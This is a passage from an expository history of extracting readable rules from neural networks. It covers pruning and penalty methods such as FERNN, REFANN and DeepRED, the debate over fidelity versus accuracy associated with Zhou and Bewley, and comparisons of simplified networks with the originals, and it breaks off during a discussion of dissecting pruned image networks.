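Setiono and Liu call the fidelity of their rules high but give no figure. On sonar, if the accuracies of the rules and the pruned network come from the same test cases, the rules' fidelity to that network could be anywhere between 74.0% and 96.8%. The same calculation isn't possible for the dense network because they don't report its accuracy. NeuroLinear's networks started closer to ordinary ones than NeuroRule's did, but pruning and retraining could still change them just as much.

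### Leaving the weights alone

Retraining takes time, and it is also the stage at which a pruned network can move away from the dense one. In 2000 Setiono presented FERNN, a faster method that starts with a fully connected trained network and never retrains it. FERNN chooses hidden units by information gain, the same kind of measure that C4.5 uses to choose its tests:

gain = H(all cases) − Σ (share of cases in part k) × H(part k)

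where H = −Σ p log₂ p measures how mixed the classes are, and p is the share of each class. For two classes of equal size, H is 1. Suppose 100 cases contain 50 of class A and 50 of class B. Cutting a unit's activations at 0.2 leaves 45 A and 5 B above the cut and the reverse below it, so the gain is 0.53. A cut at −0.5 leaves 30 B below it and everything else above, for a gain of 0.40. FERNN would prefer the cut at 0.2.

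FERNN divides the activation values of each relevant hidden unit at the best cut point. It then discards the unit's small incoming weights and looks for rules that use the remaining inputs to predict which side of the cut a case falls on.

This matters for the central question because the large weights keep their values from the original training. In the earlier example with a threshold of 4.1, the small weight could decide the sign of the unit's activation. Retraining without it could change the other weights or the threshold to compensate, and the pruned network might then show no loss of accuracy. FERNN can't compensate in this way, so if a discarded weight mattered, the rules will disagree with the dense network on some cases, and anyone who has both can count those cases.

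FERNN produced trees about as small and accurate as those from a method that prunes and retrains. Because FERNN's weights were not retrained after simplification, this is some of the best evidence from these years that simplification can reveal something already present in a trained network. Compact rules could evidently come from the network's existing large weights.

This evidence is limited, because two trees of similar size and accuracy can contain different rules. FERNN's information measure also leaves out the weights from the hidden units to the outputs, so a cut may fall where a unit best separates the classes rather than where the network's prediction changes. A single cut would also miss the middle activation level of a unit like the one that encoded generations in Hinton's family trees. If the dense network was trained with a penalty, closeness to it does not show that the result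 is close to a network trained without one.

### Rules that predict numbers

The methods so far assign cases to classes. To predict a quantity such as a price, Setiono, Leow and Thong, in *Opening the Neural Network Blackbox*, replaced the curve of each hidden unit with three straight pieces instead of a few fixed values. They called the method REFANN. The middle piece is simply L(x) = x. The outer pieces touch the tanh curve at −xₘ and xₘ, where xₘ is the largest weighted sum in the training data, and they have the same slope as the curve there. The pieces meet at −x₀ and x₀:

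x₀ = (tanh(xₘ) − xₘ(1 − tanh²(xₘ))) / tanh²(xₘ)

For xₘ = 2, x₀ is 0.89, where the straight line reaches 0.89 and the curve only 0.71. The difference is largest at x₀, and it never exceeds 0.24 for any xₘ. Within the range of the training data, the rules' prediction can therefore differ from the pruned network's by at most 0.24 times the sum of the absolute values of the outgoing weights, whereas NeuroRule gave no such bound for its clusters.

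Each combination of pieces gives one rule with a linear equation for the output. One network learned to predict the performance of computers from their memory, cache and number of channels. Pruning reduced it from eight hidden units to one, and from six attributes to four. Its two rules depend on a single score:

z = 3.00 × minimum memory + 2.69 × maximum memory + 258.10 × cache + 281.53 × maximum channels

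If z is below about 111,189, the predicted performance is roughly 5.0 + 0.0012z. Above that, it is roughly −453 + 0.0053z. An extra unit of cache adds 0.31 to the prediction for a small machine and 1.37 for a large one.

The rules are about as readable as a description of a neural network can be, but they are less accurate than the pruned network. On the 21 test machines, the average error was 11.5 for the pruned network, 13.0 for the rules and 35.4 for ordinary linear regression.

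Setiono and colleagues then did what most researchers of the period had not. On ten problems, they reported the average error of the dense network, the pruned network and the rules. The table shows how much each stage changed it:

| Predicted quantity | Change from pruning | Change from straight pieces | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of abalone | +2.6% | +6.7% | 22.4 |
| Artificial data 1 | +1.2% | +1.8% | 2.5 |
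| Artificial data 2 | +1.2% | +20.8% | 34.8 |
| Insurance losses on cars | −4.2% | +8.1% | 28.9 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | +0.7% | +17.3% | 10.7 |
| Price of cars | +0.7% | +14.6% | 12.3 |
| Computer performance | +1.9% | +9.7% | 5.1 |
| House prices | +0.5% | +12.9% | 67.5 |
| Response time of a servomechanism | −6.3% | +12.0% | 8.1 |
| Time until breast cancer returns | +3.0% | +0.1% | 2.3 |

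On nine of the ten problems, the straight pieces changed the error more than pruning did, which suggests that these networks had more units than they needed. But two networks with equal errors can still make different predictions. If their average errors are e₁ and e₂, the average distance between their predictions can be anything from |e₁ − e₂| to e₁ + e₂. For house prices, where the errors were 2.260 and 2.270, the range is 0.01 to 4.53.

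A network with H hidden units can have up to 3ᴴ combinations of pieces. The house-price networks kept 6.8 hidden units on average and produced 67.5 rules from about 405 training cases, or one rule for every six houses. Setiono and colleagues advise predicting with the network instead of the rules when the relationship is highly curved.

They also note that the method works on unpruned networks. An unpruned network with eight hidden units could produce as many as 6,561 rules, but those rules would describe that network directly, to within the error of the straight pieces. Pruning here is a way to reduce the number of rules.

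### Weights of −1, 0 and 1

*Extraction of crisp logical rules using constrained backpropagation networks* (Duch, Adamczak and Grabczewski, 1997) presents C-MLP2LN, a method that adds two terms to the training error. One is weight decay, and the other forces the remaining weights to −1 or 1.

A simple penalty with the second effect is w²(w − 1)²(w + 1)². It is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and positive everywhere else. Between 0 and 1 it peaks at about 0.58, so a weight of 0.5 would fall to 0 and a weight of 0.7 would rise to 1 if nothing else acted on them. Like Blassig's GDS, the method makes hidden units easy to read as logic, but its weights can take intermediate values before they settle, which lets the rest of the network adapt.

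Duch and colleagues openly describe the method as transforming networks "into simpler networks performing logical functions". By that description, the final network replaces the original, and the rules are not meant to describe a dense network.

C-MLP2LN also builds its network by adding hidden units one at a time, and each unit supplies further rules. On a standard dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, its first rule had three conditions and was 98.5% accurate. Two rules reached 99.4%, three reached 99.9% and four reached 100%. Users can stop at any of these points, so the length of the explanation depends on how many exceptions they want to cover.

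On breast cancer data, *Logical rules extracted from data* reports an accuracy of 99.0% for C-MLP2LN and 96.0% for C4.5. But the 99.0% comes from rules found on the whole data set, so it doesn't show how well they would work on new patients. One of the rules applies only when the first attribute is exactly 6, which looks more like a fit to a few patients than a general medical pattern.

Kamruzzaman and Sarkar (2011), in *A New Data Mining Scheme Using Artificial Neural Networks*, also let the network grow, objecting that earlier methods required the experimenter to choose the number of hidden units. Their system, ESRNN, starts with one hidden unit and adds another whenever the error stops falling but is still too large. If an existing unit's output has barely changed over several rounds of training, ESRNN freezes its incoming weights to save time. It then prunes the network, clusters the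 hidden activations and extracts rules much as NeuroRule did.

Kamruzzaman and Sarkar state that the rules are as accurate as the original networks. But those networks were already kept small during training, so the comparison is even less informative about what a large ordinary network would have learned. In its last step, ESRNN replaces specific rules with more general ones until accuracy falls too low. Because this step checks the rules against the correct answers, it can make them less faithful to the network they came from.

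### Pushing activations apart

All the penalties so far act on weights. Huynh, in *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, put one on the hidden activations instead. For N training cases, with αₚₖ as the activation of hidden unit k on case p, the extra term is

E₂ = −½ Σₚ Σ_q Σₖ (αₚₖ − α_qₖ)²

Training minimizes aE + bE₂, where E is the usual squared error and the positive constants a and b add up to 1. Because of the minus sign, the total falls as the activations of different cases move apart. Working out the double sum gives a simpler form:

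E₂ = −N² × (sum of the variances of the hidden units' activations)

The penalty therefore pushes each activation away from that unit's average. In Huynh's hidden units, the activation α ranges from 0 to 1, and the push on a unit's weighted sum is proportional to (α − average) × α(1 − α). For an average of 0.5, this is 0.024 at an activation of 0.6, 0.048 at 0.8 and only 0.005 at 0.99. Activations in the middle move towards one end and stay there, which leaves many units with just two groups of values.

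Huynh calls the result a sparser representation, but the penalty does not favor units that are rarely on. Variance is greatest, at 0.25, when a unit is fully on for half of the cases and fully off for the rest. A unit that is fully on for 5% of the cases and off for the rest has a variance of only 0.0475. The penalty therefore gives little reward to a unit that detects a rare exception, such as the exception in Mozer and Smolensky's rule-plus-exception problem.

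The experiment had a useful control. Huynh trained each network with and without the new term, using the same starting weights and the same division of the data, and then extracted rules from both in the same way. The control networks had only a very weak weight decay, so they were almost ordinary networks. These are the averages over 100 runs:

| Problem | Rules without the term | Rules with it | Rule accuracy without | Rule accuracy with |
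|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveforms | 70.1 | 41.7 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Yeast proteins | 90.5 | 74.9 | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Nursery admissions | 191.7 | 136.8 | 87.9% | 87.5% |
| Splice junctions | 567.4 | 267.8 | 91.97% | 90.36% |

The number of rules fell on all four problems, and accuracy hardly changed on three of them. Huynh also tried a fifth problem, image segmentation, but left it out of the table because a penalty strong enough to reduce the number of rules also reduced accuracy. Huynh concedes that even on the four problems where the method worked, its rules were not as concise as those from rule-based programs such as C4.5.

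With the new term, pruning on splice junctions left an average of 441 of the 482 connections from the inputs, compared with only 240 without it. Huynh argues that this doesn't make the rules harder to read, because the inputs are binary and the weights don't appear in the rules. But it does show that a penalty can make activations easier to separate while leaving more connections in the network.

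The control also shows that the penalty shortened the rule sets by producing networks that were easier to describe. The same extraction procedure needed 567 rules for the nearly ordinary splice-junction networks and 268 for the penalized ones. Those 268 rules do not describe the nearly ordinary networks. The two sets of rules could give different answers on up to 17.7% of the test cases, but Huynh did not count how often they did.

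### Credit scoring

Banks had a use for these methods because a loan officer may have to justify a refusal. *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* compared NeuroRule, NeuroLinear, TREPAN and Nefclass on three real credit data sets, each in a continuous and a discretized version. Nefclass learns fuzzy rules, whose conditions (such as "high income") can be partly true.

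NeuroRule, NeuroLinear and TREPAN all produced very concise rule sets or trees with high accuracy. Since TREPAN is a pedagogical method, a bank that wants short, accurate rules may not need to prune a network or round its activations.

*Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, 2003) combined extracted rules with decision tables. A decision table lists each possible combination of conditions with its decision, so a reader can see whether the rules overlap or leave some applicants out.

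How much fidelity matters to a bank depends on whether it uses the rules or the network to make decisions. If it uses the rules, they are the true reason for a refusal, whatever the network's output. If it uses the network and the loan officer quotes the rules, the stated reason is wrong for every applicant on whom the two disagree. A network and a rule set that are each right about 75% of applicants could disagree on up to half of them.

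## The dispute over what the rules describe, 1995 to 2004

Researchers working on rule extraction often promised rules that were accurate and also explained the network. From 1995 on, critics objected that methods like NeuroRule could explain only networks that had been prepared for rule extraction. In 2004 Zhou argued that being accurate and explaining the network were incompatible goals.

### Networks that nobody prepared

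Decompositional extraction works well only if units have few connections and are almost always fully on or fully off, so some researchers used special training, starting weights or architectures to get such units. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun argued against the view that people who want rules should build their networks this way. He said this would exclude most existing networks, because hardly anyone had designed them with rules in mind. It would also discourage work on networks that spread information over many units with graded activations, an encoding that researchers often credited for good results on new cases.

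Thrun's own method, validity interval analysis, takes the network as it is. To test a rule, it assumes that the rule is false and looks for a contradiction:

1. Give each input the range of values that the rule's conditions allow.
2. Give the output the range of values that would make the rule false.
3. Narrow every unit's range to the values that are compatible with the layers before and after it.
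4. If no values are left for some unit, no input can break the rule, so the rule is true of the network.

The earlier unit with weights 4, 4 and 0.3 and a threshold of 4.1 shows the advantage. One candidate rule is "if x₁ and x₃ are on, the activation is positive". This rule is false only if 4 + 4x₂ + 0.3 − 4.1 can be zero or less, which requires x₂ to be −0.05 or less. Since x₂ can't be negative, the rule is true. The same reasoning works for the other two pairs of inputs, and no single input is enough, so the activation is positive exactly when at least two of the three inputs are on. Pruning the small third weight would leave the rule "x₁ and x₂", which is wrong about the original unit on two of the eight input patterns.

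Thrun tested the method on a network that had learned to calculate the position of a robot arm with five joints. The rules had to separate safe joint settings from those in which the arm would hit the table. One of them was short and useful: the setting is safe if the second joint is at 90.5° or less and the third at 27.3° or less, whatever the other joints do. It covered 17.1% of all possible settings. But later rules covered less and less:

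| Number of rules | Share of settings covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

A list of 10,000 rules is too long for anyone to read, but much of its length comes from the problem rather than the network's encoding. Each rule describes a box in the space of joint settings, and the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fit it exactly. Describing an equally accurate pruned network would also take many boxes. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that any method could ever turn every network into a short and accurate set of rules.

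### Special training as a cost

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, gave the field its standard criteria for comparing methods. One of the three, Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, lists five:

- expressive power, or what kinds of rules a method can produce;
- translucency, or whether it looks at individual units or treats the network as a closed box;
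- the quality of the rules;
- algorithmic complexity, or how much computation it needs;
- portability, or how wide a range of networks it can handle.

In *Understanding the data*, Duch lists specialized training schemes, instead of portability, as one of the ways the methods differ. Rule quality consists of accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and conditions. Rules are consistent if those from different training runs classify new cases in the same way.

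By these criteria, NeuroRule did well on comprehensibility but badly on portability, because it needed special training. The criteria couldn't determine whether its short rules justified that training, because the answer depends on what the rules are for. According to Diederich, the survey gave several reasons for extracting rules, including predicting where a network will fail, comparing it with a specification, and discovering new relationships in data. An engineer predicting failures needs rules that match the network's mistakes, while a scientist looking for new relationships needs rules that are true, whether or not they match the network.

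Craven was less willing to accept special training. He defined rule extraction as the task of taking a trained network and its training data and producing a readable description that closely approximates the network's predictions. He argued that a good method should not require special training or a particular architecture. The methods he said fell short included Setiono and Liu's and one that he and Shavlik had published in 1993.

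His main argument concerned inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. People choose neural networks for a problem when this bias leads to better predictions than other methods give. Special training changes the bias. If the ordinary network is the one that suits the problem, a specially trained network may provide readable rules, but "we have really dodged the issue" of how to extract rules from the ordinary one.

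One can easily check whether this objection applies to a particular problem by training both kinds of network and comparing their accuracy on new cases. If the specially trained network is just as accurate, a user who wants good predictions loses nothing by using it. But the comparison can't show whether the two networks learned the same thing.

### Extracting rules or learning a simple network

Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, described two ways to get a readable model with neural networks. One is to extract rules from a trained network, and the other is to train a network simple enough to read directly. Fidelity isn't an issue for the second method, because the simple network doesn't have to match any other network.

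Their example of a simple network came from a program called BBP. It starts with no inputs and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the input that best predicts the class. After each addition, it gives more weight to the training cases that the new input got wrong, so that the next input makes up for them. The finished network has no hidden units and classifies a case by a weighted vote of its inputs. These are the results on three problems from molecular biology:

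| Problem | Ordinary networks | BBP | C4.5 | Features used by ordinary networks | Features used by BBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 93.6% | 93.6% | 84.9% | 464 | 171 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 92.7% | 85.0% | 57 | 30 |
| Splice junctions | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.5% | 60 | 56 |

This is evidence against Thrun's worry that simple networks would do worse on new cases. On these problems, networks without hidden units were at most 0.8 percentage points less accurate. The results also show why accuracy is a poor guide to what a network has learned. On protein-coding DNA, the two kinds of network were equally accurate, although one used 464 features and the other 171.

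NeuroRule combines the two approaches. Its penalty and pruning loop produce a simple network, and RX then extracts rules from it. Craven discussed the method as rule extraction, which is correct if the rules are meant to describe the pruned network. But if NeuroRule were applied to a network already in use, the pruning loop would retrain its weights, and the rules would describe the resulting simpler network, not the original. TREPAN could work with the original network unchanged, and FERNN would at least not retrain it.

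### The case for shaping

A defender of shaping can accept all this and ask why it matters to a database user, who can easily check and apply four accurate rules but could do little with 10,000 that follow every detail of an ordinary network.

The ordinary network is also a less natural standard than it seems. In a chapter on predicting how long patients will survive, Ripley and Ripley report that most experts thought weight decay should always be used, because it improves predictions on new cases and speeds up training. Yet most software packages and almost all the medical studies they reviewed left it out. Thrun was therefore probably right that existing networks had not been prepared for extraction, but many of them might have been better with a weight-decay penalty.

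Ripley and Ripley also point out that training from different starting weights usually leads to networks that make different predictions, and that the differences are not always small, so there is no single ordinary network for a given set of data. Suppose a network trained with a penalty disagrees with an ordinary one on 6% of cases. If two ordinary networks with different starting weights also disagree on 6%, there is no sign that the penalty changed the predictions more than a new random start would have. A fair test of shaping therefore needs to measure how often ordinary networks disagree with each other. But that disagreement is not a reason to dismiss a difference between a dense network and its own pruned version, because pruning starts from one particular network.

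Another argument is that an unshaped network may have no short description. Craven acknowledged that on difficult problems it might be impossible to find rules that are both simple and highly faithful. This can happen with parity, the task of deciding whether the number of inputs that are on is odd or even. Changing any one input reverses the correct answer, so a rule that leaves out an input is wrong for half the patterns it covers. Each rule must therefore mention every input and can cover only one input pattern. With 20 inputs, it takes 524,288 rules to list the odd cases. A network can compute parity for the same inputs with 20 hidden units. Unit k is on if at least k inputs are on, and the output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones.

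Pruning can't shorten the rules here, because the task itself makes them long. A richer rule language would need only ten rules, such as "exactly 3 of the 20 inputs are on". Shaping helps only when the task has a short solution and an ordinary network would learn a longer one, as Hanson and Pratt's typical network did when it used seven lines where three would do. Even if a short set of rules exists, it may be hard to find. Diederich cites a proof by Golea that finding the shortest if-then description of a trained network is computationally hard in the worst case.

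The most ambitious defense of shaping is that pruning removes only what the task doesn't need, so the pruned network contains the essence of what the dense network learned. But the dense network may have used parts that the task doesn't need. NeuroRule's pruned network, for example, relied on commission in place of a salary input that carried almost the same information, but the dense network could have used both. Preserved accuracy shows only that the removed part was unnecessary on the test cases.

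### Zhou's dilemma

For several years researchers generally judged extracted rules by all four measures of quality. Zhou showed that fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network makes a mistake.

Let h, N and R again stand for the correct answer, the network's answer and the rules' answer. Now add one more test case, t, and consider what the rules can do with it:

| Network's answer to t | Rules' answer to t | Accuracy | Fidelity |
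|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Same as the network's | Gains | Gains |
| Correct | Different | Loses | Loses |
| Wrong | Same as the network's | Loses | Gains |
| Wrong | Correct | Gains | Loses |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | Loses | Loses |

The last row is possible only if there are more than two classes. When the network is wrong, N(t) and h(t) differ, so R(t) can't equal both, however good the extraction method is.

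The size of the conflict follows from the table. A case that the network gets right can count towards both measures, but a case that it gets wrong can count towards only one. If the network's error rate is e, then

fidelity + accuracy ≤ 2 − e

If a network is right on 90% of cases, the accuracy and fidelity of the rules extracted from it can add up to at most 190%, so rules that are 96% accurate can have a fidelity of at most 94%. Rules with perfect fidelity have the same accuracy as the network, 90%.

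Zhou had met the problem in practice with an algorithm that he and two colleagues had published in 2003. One setting produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, while another produced rules with high accuracy and moderate fidelity. The usual criteria gave no reason to prefer either setting. He also listed six studies in which extracted rules were more accurate on new cases than the networks they came from. In such studies, raising fidelity to 100% would make the rules less accurate.

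Zhou's solution was to separate two goals. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the aim is an accurate and readable model, and the network is only a tool for finding it, so fidelity to the network should not count. He thought this was the field's main goal, because people use a neural network when it predicts better than other methods and should use another method when it doesn't.

The aim of rule extraction *for* neural networks is to understand how a particular trained network works, so fidelity is essential and accuracy should not count. Zhou adds that it is undesirable for such rules to be more accurate than the network. Suppose a network misdiagnoses 10 patients out of 100, and rules extracted from it misdiagnose only 6. The rules must correctly diagnose at least 4 patients whom the network misdiagnoses. A doctor who reads the rules to learn when to distrust the network would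 get no warning about those patients.

Some researchers did put fidelity first. For example, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) reported very high fidelity between its rules and the network. By Zhou's standard, that is the right kind of evidence for a claim about a network, but it does not show whether the rules are a good model of the world.

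Zhou kept consistency as a criterion for both goals, which is questionable when the goal is to describe the network. If two training runs produce networks that disagree on 8% of cases, perfectly faithful rules for the two networks must also disagree on those cases. More consistent rules would be less faithful to at least one of the networks.

NeuroRule's aim was extraction using networks, and the measures reported for it, such as accuracy and the number of rules, suited that aim. The claim that "the network can be understood" belongs to extraction for networks and needed a fidelity figure, which was not reported. Zhou's definitions also assume a single trained network, while shaping produces several. A pruned network that is more accurate than the dense one is a better classifier, but pruning has removed some of the dense network's mistakes, which someone trying to understand the dense network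 would need to know about.

### White boxes and black boxes

The old confusion returned later, when interest in explaining opaque models grew far beyond the study of small networks. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) restated Zhou's distinction in newer terms. Researchers who build a white box want a readable model to replace the opaque one, so they should optimize accuracy and may discard the black box at the end. Researchers who interpret a black box keep it in use, so they should optimize fidelity and treat the readable model as a scientific instrument, never as a competitor. Bewley sees "no coherent halfway point" between the two.

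Bewley studied agents, programs that choose a series of actions, such as steering a car. There is usually no single correct action to compare with, so the counterpart of accuracy is how well the agent does overall. Bewley and colleagues had trained decision trees to copy car-driving programs. The largest trees chose the same action as the program they copied more than 99.9% of the time on unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

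Close copies can behave differently partly because errors build up. A slightly different turn of the wheel takes the car to a slightly different place, where the next decision is different too. The tree soon faces situations the original program would never have got into. Fidelity therefore depends on whether researchers measure it in situations the original program encounters or in those the tree encounters. Bewley criticizes a 2018 study on this point. In that study, Bastani and colleagues trained a tree to match an agent in the situations the tree encountered, then analyzed the tree to prove that the agent itself was stable.

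The claim that there is no halfway point is too strong for rules that are still far from the limit set by the network's errors. The fidelity and accuracy of TREPAN's tree on the heart disease problem added up to 175.9%, while the limit for that network was 184.5%. Correcting the tree on patients whom the network classified correctly would have raised both measures. The choice between fidelity and accuracy is unavoidable only for cases that the network gets wrong, but those are often the cases that matter most to someone deciding whether to trust the network.

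### How little accuracy says about fidelity

Many studies reported only that the rules were about as accurate as the network. For problems with two classes, a short calculation shows exactly what information is missing. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two models on the same cases, and let s be the share of cases that both get wrong. With only two possible answers, models that are both wrong give the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong:

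disagreement = (e₁ − s) + (e₂ − s) = e₁ + e₂ − 2s

The limits on fidelity given earlier follow from this formula. Disagreement is |e₁ − e₂| when the models share as many mistakes as possible, and e₁ + e₂ when they share none. If two models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 1% of cases and agree on about 82%, close to the minimum of 80%. Fidelity of 82% between such models would therefore not show that the rules had captured anything about the network except the task itself.

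(With more than two classes, the same limits apply, but the formula doesn't, because two models can be wrong in different ways.)

The range of possible fidelity is very wide when a problem is hard. Craven and Shavlik describe a study in which Lawrence and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict whether exchange rates would rise or fall, then extracted finite-state machines from them. The networks were right 53.4% of the time and the machines 53.1%. If both figures come from the same cases, the machines could have agreed with the networks on anywhere from 6.5% to 99.7% of them. The similar accuracies are almost no evidence that the machines describe the networks.

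When a study reports fidelity as well as both accuracies, the formula gives the number of shared errors. Craven and Shavlik reported all three for TREPAN, so it is possible to work out how many of each network's errors the extracted tree reproduced, again assuming the same test cases throughout:

| Problem | Network errors | Tree errors | Disagreement | Both wrong | Share of network's errors reproduced |
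|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 15.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 13.90% | 90% |
| Congressional voting | 7.8% | 9.2% | 4.1% | 6.45% | 83% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 5.9% | 8.6% | 7.6% | 3.45% | 58% |
| Promoters in DNA | 9.4% | 12.4% | 14.3% | 3.75% | 40% |

The trees for heart disease and protein-coding DNA had similar fidelity, 94.1% and 92.4%, but the first reproduced nine in ten of its network's mistakes and the second fewer than six in ten. When the aim is to explain a network, the share of mistakes reproduced, shown in the last column, is more informative than overall fidelity, because any accurate model will agree with an accurate network on most easy cases.

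### The same answers by different steps

Even perfect fidelity leaves a question open for methods that describe hidden units. The two networks below both answer 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is on. Network A answers 1 if its first hidden unit is on and its second is off. Network B answers 1 if either of its hidden units is on.

| x₁ | x₂ | A, unit 1: x₁ or x₂ | A, unit 2: x₁ and x₂ | B, unit 1: x₁ and not x₂ | B, unit 2: x₂ and not x₁ | Answer of both |
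|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rules that link the inputs directly to the answer would have 100% fidelity to both networks. The intermediate rules for A would also have 100% fidelity to B's answers, although no hidden unit in B computes "x₁ or x₂" or "x₁ and x₂".

Zhou's proposal has a gap because he describes the goal of extraction for networks as understanding how a network works, but fidelity measures only whether the rules give the same answers as the network. Rules with low fidelity can't describe the mechanism correctly, and even rules with high fidelity may not.

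Deliberately changing a network can distinguish the two mechanisms. With the second hidden unit switched off, A gives the wrong answer when both inputs are on, and B gives the wrong answer when only x₂ is on. The intermediate rules for A predict A's new mistake but not B's. The same test could compare a dense network with its pruned version, provided it is clear which hidden units correspond.

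## Experiments that compared simplified deep networks with the originals

By the mid-2010s, the networks that people wanted to understand had many hidden layers. Engineers were pruning such networks to fit them into phones and other small devices, rather than to make them easier to understand. A smaller copy was useful only if it behaved like the original, so some researchers counted how often the two agreed. Lu and colleagues could have done the same in 1995 but did not.

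### A parity network built by hand

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, extended decompositional extraction to any number of hidden layers. Their algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Run the training cases through the network and record every activation.
2. Use C4.5 to grow a tree that predicts the class from the activations in the last hidden layer.
3. For each condition in that tree, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", grow another tree that predicts from the layer before whether the condition holds.
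4. Repeat until all conditions refer to inputs, then substitute the rules into one another and delete contradictions and repetitions.

One experiment used a hand-built network with very few connections that computed the parity of eight inputs. Given 150 of the 256 possible input patterns, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network perfectly. C4.5, applied directly to the inputs and the network's outputs, never did better than chance.

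DeepRED needed fewer patterns because each tree only has to learn how a unit depends on a few others in the layer before. Zilke and colleagues point out that the patterns 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough for parity on four inputs. Together, these patterns contain every combination of the first two inputs and every combination of the last two.

The final rule set had 128 rules with eight conditions each. Any network that computes parity would give the same list, so the list doesn't show how this network computes it. The intermediate rules are more informative, and they exactly reproduced the features built into the hidden layers. Extraction can therefore recover a network's internal logic, at least when that logic was designed to be simple.

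DeepRED had mixed results on four trained networks. It finished 64 of 129 runs, and the others exceeded the memory or time limits. On a network that recognized handwritten digits, it finished only after some inputs were removed. Its rules were better than C4.5's on one of two artificial problems and worse on the other.

### Retraining networks whose logic was known

In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) could not repeat the parity result on ordinary networks. They trained fully connected networks of the same shape, in some cases on all the patterns, and extracted rules from a subset. Most of the logic was now between the inputs and the first hidden layer, in rules that each depended on most of the inputs. On patterns left out of the extraction, the rules were never more than 50% accurate, and they got worse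 as the number of training patterns grew. Generalizing from similar patterns fails on parity because a pattern's closest neighbors all belong to the other class.

González and colleagues then retrained networks in two ways to make extraction easier. The first was pruning. NeuroRule had chosen which connections to remove by the size of their weights, but González and colleagues ignored size and started with connections whose neighbors were still mostly in place, so that the pruning spread evenly. After each removal they retrained the network in blocks of 1,000 passes through the data. If accuracy returned to within 1% of its original level, they left the connection out. Otherwise they restored it and did not try removing it again. Since a removed connection could have carried a large weight, this procedure relied heavily on retraining to recover accuracy.

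The second way, polarization, penalizes hidden units for activations in the middle of the range. If m is the average size of a unit's activation, ignoring its sign, the penalty is

0.99 ln(0.99 / m) + 0.01 ln(0.01 / (1 − m))

This penalty is zero at m = 0.99, 0.07 at m = 0.9 and 0.64 at m = 0.5. It avoids a drawback of Huynh's penalty, which favored units that are on for half of the cases. A unit that is close to 1 on 5% of cases and close to −1 on the rest gets as low a penalty as one that is close to 1 on half of the cases and close to −1 on the other half.

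The main experiment used 20 Boolean functions of 6 to 14 variables: parity and 19 random combinations of "and", "or" and "not". González and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers until the networks gave the right answer for every possible input, so accuracy and fidelity are the same for them.

Pruning made the intermediate rules much more compact without substantially changing the accuracy of the final rules. But it also moved activations towards the middle of the range. When rule conditions were limited to whether a unit's activation was above or below zero, the rules from pruned networks became clearly less accurate. Polarizing a network before pruning prevented this, but far fewer connections could then be removed.

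Pruning also helped when only some of the inputs were available for extraction. When a quarter were available, rules from pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5's on the remaining inputs for 16 of the 20 functions. Rules from networks that had not been retrained did not differ significantly in accuracy from C4.5's. On parity, the problem that had prompted the work, every variant's accuracy was about 50% or lower.

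Did these rules recover the network's logic or the target's? González and colleagues print the intermediate rules for one function before and after retraining, which makes it possible to check. The function is true if x₁, x₃ and x₅ are all on, or if x₂ is the only one of x₀, x₂, x₃, x₄ and x₅ that is on. These are the rules for the first hidden layer:

| Unit | Original network | Polarized and pruned network |
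|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ and x₃ | x₁ and x₃ |
| 5 | not in the rules | x₂ and not x₃ |
| 6 | x₂ and none of x₀, x₃, x₄, x₅ | not in the rules |
| 7 | five alternatives, involving all six inputs | not in the rules |
| 8 | four alternatives, involving five inputs | x₅ |
| 9 | not in the rules | neither x₀ nor x₄ |

For both networks, substituting the rules into one another gives exactly the target function. In the original network, the conditions for units 7 and 8 look complicated, but when x₁ and x₃ are on, at least one of them holds if and only if x₅ is on. The final rules are therefore true of both networks, and would be true of any other network that had learned the function.

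The intermediate rules differ. One unit of the original network detected the whole second half of the function, whereas the retrained network divided that task among three units. Of the six units in the table, only unit 0 kept its rule. In this example, retraining replaced most of the first layer's logic with a tidier version, so the new rules do not correctly describe the other five units of the original network.

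Even in the tidy network, one unit in the second layer is near 1 for one half of the function, near −1 for the other half and somewhere in between when the function is false. Treating the unit as either on or off would lose the distinction between these three cases.

### Do pruned networks keep the same units?

In image networks, researchers can compare hidden units directly, without extracting rules. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, did this for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs. They examined 2,048 units in its last group of layers. Each unit has an activation for every region of a picture, and they compared the regions where this activation was highest with areas that people had labeled as, for example, a color, an object or a scene. They counted a unit as interpretable if the overlap exceeded 5% of the combined area.

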